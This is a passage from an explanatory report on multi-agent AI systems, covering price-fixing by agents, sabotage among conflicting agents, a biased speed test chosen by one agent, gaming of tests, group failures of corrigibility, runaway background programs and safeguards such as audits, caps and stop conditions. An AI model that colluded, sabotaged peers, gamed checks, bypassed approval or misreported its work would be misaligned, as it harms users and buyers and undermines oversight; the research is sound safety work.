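Agents can also fix prices without any threat or training aimed at business. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. High prices served all the sellers, so the local rewards agreed well with the sellers' combined profit but conflicted with the interests of the buyers, whom no reward represented.

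In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each agent tried to run its own jobs, and some wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. As in the Braess network, each agent's reward left out the congestion its requests caused for the other agents.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 such group-level risks, using models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the agents' roles and goals the same and varied how the agents interacted. In one simulation, agents queued for time on graphics processors, and in four of six trials some of them formed a coalition that took the cheap hours and shut the others out. With only six trials, the true rate could be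 from about 22% to 96%. The collusion rate when the prompts emphasised the agents' personas is also unclear, because the project's summary gives three out of five trials in one place and one in three in another.

Some of the 15 risks do not come from conflicting rewards. In a simulated medical team, a guideline analyst recommended the standard treatment and an agent playing a senior clinician recommended a different one. The other agents sided with the senior clinician in all ten runs. They had no private interest in that treatment, so correcting their rewards would not have helped.

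Huang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks alone. Their evidence is strongest for simple instructions. Agents warned against collusion kept looking for ways to exploit the situation when they stood to gain and the environment did not enforce the rule. For conflicts over resources, Huang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the environment's rules, such as how it allocates a scarce resource.

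### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Two instructions can be reasonable individually but impossible to carry out together. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to convert a program on a shared computer from Python, each into a different language. The copies did not know at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

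Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts, writing scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguising malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended in a lockout or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In successful runs, the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions, removed their malicious code and often asked a person to decide.

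More capable models were not consistently more peaceful. In some runs, agents based on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 locked out the other agents before negotiating with them.

The experimenters built the conflict into the task, so it is not an example of rewards drifting apart during learning. The experiment also does not show how often such conflicts arise, although Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use. Obedience does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, since nobody had told them to sabotage anyone and they could have stopped and asked for help. Anthropic tested no separate remedy, but it suggests giving agents something like the reputations, courts and shared norms that help people settle disputes.

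Even when agents settled a conflict peacefully, the result could differ from what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the fastest. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Its version won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set.

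## How can such a system be tested and kept within limits?

The three agents in Anthropic's experiment came into conflict only because they shared a computer, so testing any one of them alone would not have revealed the problem. Testing parts separately can also miss instability, because parts that are stable on their own can form a system that never settles.

### A stability budget

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analysed an AI agent that controls a physical process, such as a vehicle, and can change its own controller while it runs. They define five levels of authority, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it:

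| Level | What the agent can change during operation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: it follows a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its memory and the controller's settings |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses, from a fixed list |
| 4 | How parts such as estimation, planning and control connect |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of the controller |

At level 3, an agent may switch between two controllers that would each remove the error if left running. Eslami and Yu measure the error with a Lyapunov function, which shrinks at a rate of at least γ under a given controller. Each controller has its own function, so a switch can multiply the measured error by up to a factor ν. In their simulation, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2. An agent that switches every second could multiply the error by 2.2 × e^(−0.609), or about 1.2, each time. If it switches every two seconds, the factor is at most about 0.65 and the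 error dies away. The break-even interval is ln ν / γ, or about 1.30 seconds.

Fast adaptation and delay both weaken the recovery between switches. Leaving out two similar terms for changes to the agent's goals and architecture, the condition for stability is

γ > Lρ + βτ + (ln ν) / T

Here ρ is the fastest rate at which the agent changes its settings, τ is the longest total delay (including reasoning and tool calls), and T is the average time between switches. L and β set how much of γ adaptation and delay use up. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget because all the mechanisms draw on the same γ.

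The budget is 0.609. With their values for L and β (0.8 and 2.5), an adaptation rate of 0.3 uses 0.24, a delay of a tenth of a second uses 0.25, and switching every three seconds uses 0.26. Any two of these fit within the budget, but all three add up to 0.75, so an engineer who tested them only in pairs would find nothing wrong. Over budget, the theorem no longer guarantees stability, though the system may still be stable.

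In Eslami and Yu's simulations, the error died away when the system used 0.39 of the budget and grew when it used 5.27 times the budget, but these cases are too far apart to locate the limit. Another simulation, without adaptation or delay, became unstable when the agent switched more often than about every 1.2 seconds according to the paper's text, or every 1.35 seconds according to a figure caption. Both are close to the predicted interval of 1.30 seconds. But the prediction uses γ from one controller and leaves out another term in the simulated equations, which still acts when the delay is zero. Including that term would cut γ to about 0.10 and raise the predicted interval to nearly eight seconds, so the close match may be a coincidence.

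An agent can respect the switching limit by waiting for a clear advantage before it switches, a rule known as hysteresis. Suppose a positive score favours one controller and a negative score favours the other. If the agent switches to the first only when the score passes +10, and to the second only when it passes −10, the score must move 20 points between switches. If the score changes by at most 5 points per second, the switches are at least four seconds apart.

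Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their condition is conservative and that its constants are hard to estimate for a language model. They also ignore errors in interpreting language and model only one agent. In a team, one agent may control the adaptation rate and another the switching, so neither can check the total. Eslami and Yu suggest that the agents share a budget or that a supervisor enforce it, but leave both to future work.

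### Which guarantees exist for several agents?

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a September survey, found that the guarantees depend on what the language model does:

- If it writes a controller that conventional software verifies before use, the usual proofs apply.
- If it adjusts goals or limits every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller handles the fast decisions, that controller can keep its own guarantee, provided that a filter checks the model's settings.
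- If it chooses the actions directly, the evidence is weak and empirical. Teams of language models that coordinate in text belong here.

Stability proofs exist for systems of several agents when the agents follow simple rules, such as averaging with their neighbours (see section 6). A language model could supervise such a network by changing which agents are linked. But extra links can sharply reduce the delay the network tolerates, so a proof for one set of links may not hold for another.

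Du and Chan also outline a possible stability proof for a supervised system. If the inner loop stays bounded under disturbances, and large errors by the language model are rare enough, the system should stay within a range that grows with the size of those errors and the time between calls to the model. They present this as a template rather than a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

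*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a similar gap in tools that monitor or restrict language-model agents. Each tool acts on a single turn or a single agent, and none gives a minimum probability that a whole pipeline will follow its rules. Multiplying the agents' separate success rates doesn't give that minimum either, because agents tend to fail on the same tasks. The paper cites a study in which three agents made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the error cases, so a designer can't assume they are right because they agree.

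### Agents that defer alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, modify it and shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible as a group. In their model, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as the other two options.

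In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same company, and both want the company to profit. Each believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and the company gets 40% of the first one's value plus 60% of the second's. A manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, and would approve a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time. Agent 1 expects these profits:

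| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 is off | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

When agent 1 is tested with agent 2 switched off, it waits, and so passes. When agent 2 is present, agent 1 launches without asking, because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects would lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does best to launch too. This is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

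Rewarding every agent with the system score would not solve this problem, because the agents already share the same payoff but disagree about what is good for the company.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that corrigibility carries over to groups of any size if the value of the agents' combined actions is the sum of their separate values. A small departure from this sum can break corrigibility. With the same uncertainty and the same manager, an agent stops waiting once it values its action at more than 0.5. An agent that values its action at 0.4 would therefore wait. But if its action and another agent's together bring an extra 0.15, its action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it no longer waits.

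The result depends on the manager making mistakes, because if the manager always chose the best option, waiting would be at least as good as acting, whatever the other agent did. The campaign example is also close to the threshold, at 0.48. The agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and don't learn, and the paper includes no experiments with language models. It proves that tests of single agents can miss this failure but gives no estimate of how often it would happen.

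In an example from an earlier version of the paper, two countries' cyber-defence systems each receive a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately. Agrawal and colleagues show that both outcomes are equilibria. A test in which both systems wait therefore does not rule out the worse outcome, since each system may act immediately if it predicts that the other will.

### Testing the whole loop

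Without a certificate, the designer has to measure how the agents respond together. A small change to their signal is a good first test. Suppose 100 agents are evenly split between the two servers, and the designer reports 55 jobs on server 1 instead of 50. If the report were true, moving five jobs would restore the balance, so if ten leave on average, the gain is 2. The time the agents take to respond is the delay. If the load normally varies by about five jobs between rounds, a single trial is too noisy, but averaging 25 trials reduces the random error to about one job.

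The designer can then compare the result with the limits from section 6, where the gain had to stay below 2 with current information and below 1 with information one round old. Language-model agents can far exceed these limits. In that section's road experiment, 27 agents once left a road that had only four too many, a gain of nearly 7.

Repeating the test with more agents shows how their corrections add up. If five agents have a combined gain of 0.4 and ten have 0.8, each adds 0.08. With information one round old, twelve agents should settle and thirteen should not. The designer should check this prediction by testing larger groups, since agents may react differently in them. Larger changes and different starting splits are also worth testing, because a system can have several equilibria. The designer has to repeat the measurements whenever the model, prompt or report format changes.

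Stability tests can't show whether the agents are doing the right thing. To check that, the designer needs an audit score, which measures the real goal independently and is never used to reward or train the agents. Hu and colleagues' strict programming tests in section 8 are an example. If the training score rises from 70% to 90% while the audit score stays at 70%, the agents have probably found a way to raise the training score without doing better work, or the training tasks have become easier.

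An audit needs enough tasks to distinguish a real decline from chance. For a fall from 70% to 65%, that means roughly 670 tasks in each sample. The tasks should also cover situations that the training score leaves out. As section 8 describes, GPT-5.5 gamed the tests mainly after a failed first attempt, so an audit limited to first attempts would have missed most of its gaming.

An audit score can also lose its independence. A designer who tries 50 versions of the rewards and keeps the one with the best audit score is selecting for that score, even if no agent ever sees it. The designer can check the score against a second set of audit tasks kept for rare use.

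Even a careful test covers few cases compared with full use. If 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a system that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. Expanding deployment in stages limits the damage while the designer collects more evidence.

A small pilot can give false reassurance when the agents affect each other. Suppose 5 of 100 agents receive a new policy and each adds 0.02 to the collective gain. The pilot's gain is 0.1, but if all 100 agents switched, the gain would be 2. At each stage, the designer should check for problems and also measure the gain to predict what it will be at the next stage.

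### Overload that outlasts its cause

A system can recover from every small disturbance and still fail after a large one. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. Clients resend any request that times out. During a brief outage every request fails, so the clients send 160 per second. When the server comes back up, it is overloaded. It processes old requests that have already timed out, so the new ones time out too and the clients keep retrying.

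*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of failure, in which an overload continues after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) linked it to at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Both papers cover conventional cloud systems, but language-model agents can also retry aggressively, as some did in section 9.

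In the example, even after the original fault is fixed, an operator still has to stop the retries or cut new demand below 50 requests per second, so that doubled traffic fits within the server's capacity. Before deployment, the designer can reproduce an outage in an isolated copy of the system, end it, and check whether the load returns to normal without intervention.

### Limits while the system runs

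A cap on each update limits the effect of one misleading measurement, and a minimum interval between updates gives the agents time to respond. Both would have helped the operator in section 5 who raised a toll far beyond the 20 that was needed. If each change could add at most 5 and had to last 44 rounds, the operator would see the load reach its target at a toll of 20, after about 176 rounds. But these limits would also slow the system's response to a real emergency.

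A cap on the size of each update can't correct an update that goes in the wrong direction. A limit of 2% per week still lets a setting grow to 2.8 times its original value in a year. The designer can prevent such slow drift by also limiting how far the setting can move from the last version that passed an audit.

Stop conditions end an activity after a fixed time, number of steps or cost. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for ways to make language-model agents fail. The agents had email, chat accounts and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, without saying when to stop.

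The length of this exchange is uncertain. The February version of *Agents of Chaos* reports that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The project's website, which links to the logs, gives a duration of about an hour, after which the agents cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The one-hour figure appears to be a correction. If the exchange did last nine days, a spending limit might not have stopped it, since a single long task can use more than 60,000 tokens, but a limit on time or on the number of messages would have.

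In other cases, agents left programs running. When a researcher asked one agent to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping rule and reported that the setup was complete. It later recognised that many such programs would waste resources, but didn't stop the ones it had started. An expiry time on every background program would limit this kind of damage.

An agent may also decide to stop but be unable to do so. One agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to block messages and kept answering new ones. The stop condition therefore has to be in software outside the agent.

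Operators can also stop agents by mistake. Before the planned experiment, an owner took down one of two agents that were exchanging messages because he or she assumed they were in an endless loop, though a person had been prompting them every few messages. A log of what triggered each message would have shown this, and a pause is easier to reverse than a shutdown. The cases in *Agents of Chaos* show that these failures can happen, but the researchers were trying to cause them and did not estimate how often they would occur.

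When a stop condition halts the agents, the rest of the system may still need their work, so the designer should prepare a simple fallback. In the two-server example, choosing a server by coin toss would do nearly as well as an even split. In Du and Chan's model, the system keeps its last accepted setting if a call to the language model fails. That works for a short interruption. If the setting itself caused the trouble, the operator should restore an older version. Falling back also switches controllers, so a system that repeatedly enters and leaves its fallback can become unstable. Requiring a quiet period before the agents resume reduces this risk.

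Agents that repeatedly break a rule may need penalties. Graduated sanctions start small and increase with each violation, for example from a lower request quota to a suspension. A mild first penalty does little harm if the accusation was false. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graduated sanctions in many communities that had managed shared resources such as pastures and fisheries for generations.

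Deterrence is the weak point. If breaking a rule gains an agent 1 unit and the system catches one violation in five, only a penalty above 5 makes the violation unprofitable on average. A smaller first penalty works only if the agent expects the next to be larger. A language-model agent with no memory of earlier penalties can't learn from them, so the sanction has to restrict its permissions or affect its owner. The system must also enforce the penalties it threatens. In the DeepMind experiment, some agents decided that the threatened loss of credit was a bluff.

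The evidence for these measures on language-model agents is uneven:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Independent tests outside the reward | Hu and colleagues used them to detect gaming in code |
| Verifiers that approve or reject work | Hu and colleagues tested them: they blocked most gamed code but also some genuine solutions |
| Caps, minimum intervals and hysteresis | The ARPANET used caps; Eslami and Yu simulated minimum intervals without a language model |
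| External stop conditions | Shapira and colleagues documented failures without them but did not test the remedy |
| Fallback to a fixed setting | Du and Chan include it in their model but report no test of it |
| Graduated sanctions | Anthropic suggested reputations and courts for agents but did not test them |

The road experiment would be an easy way to test a cap. Researchers could let no more than five of the 50 agents change road each day, so a 29/21 split could become 24/26 at worst. They could then compare travel times with and without the cap.
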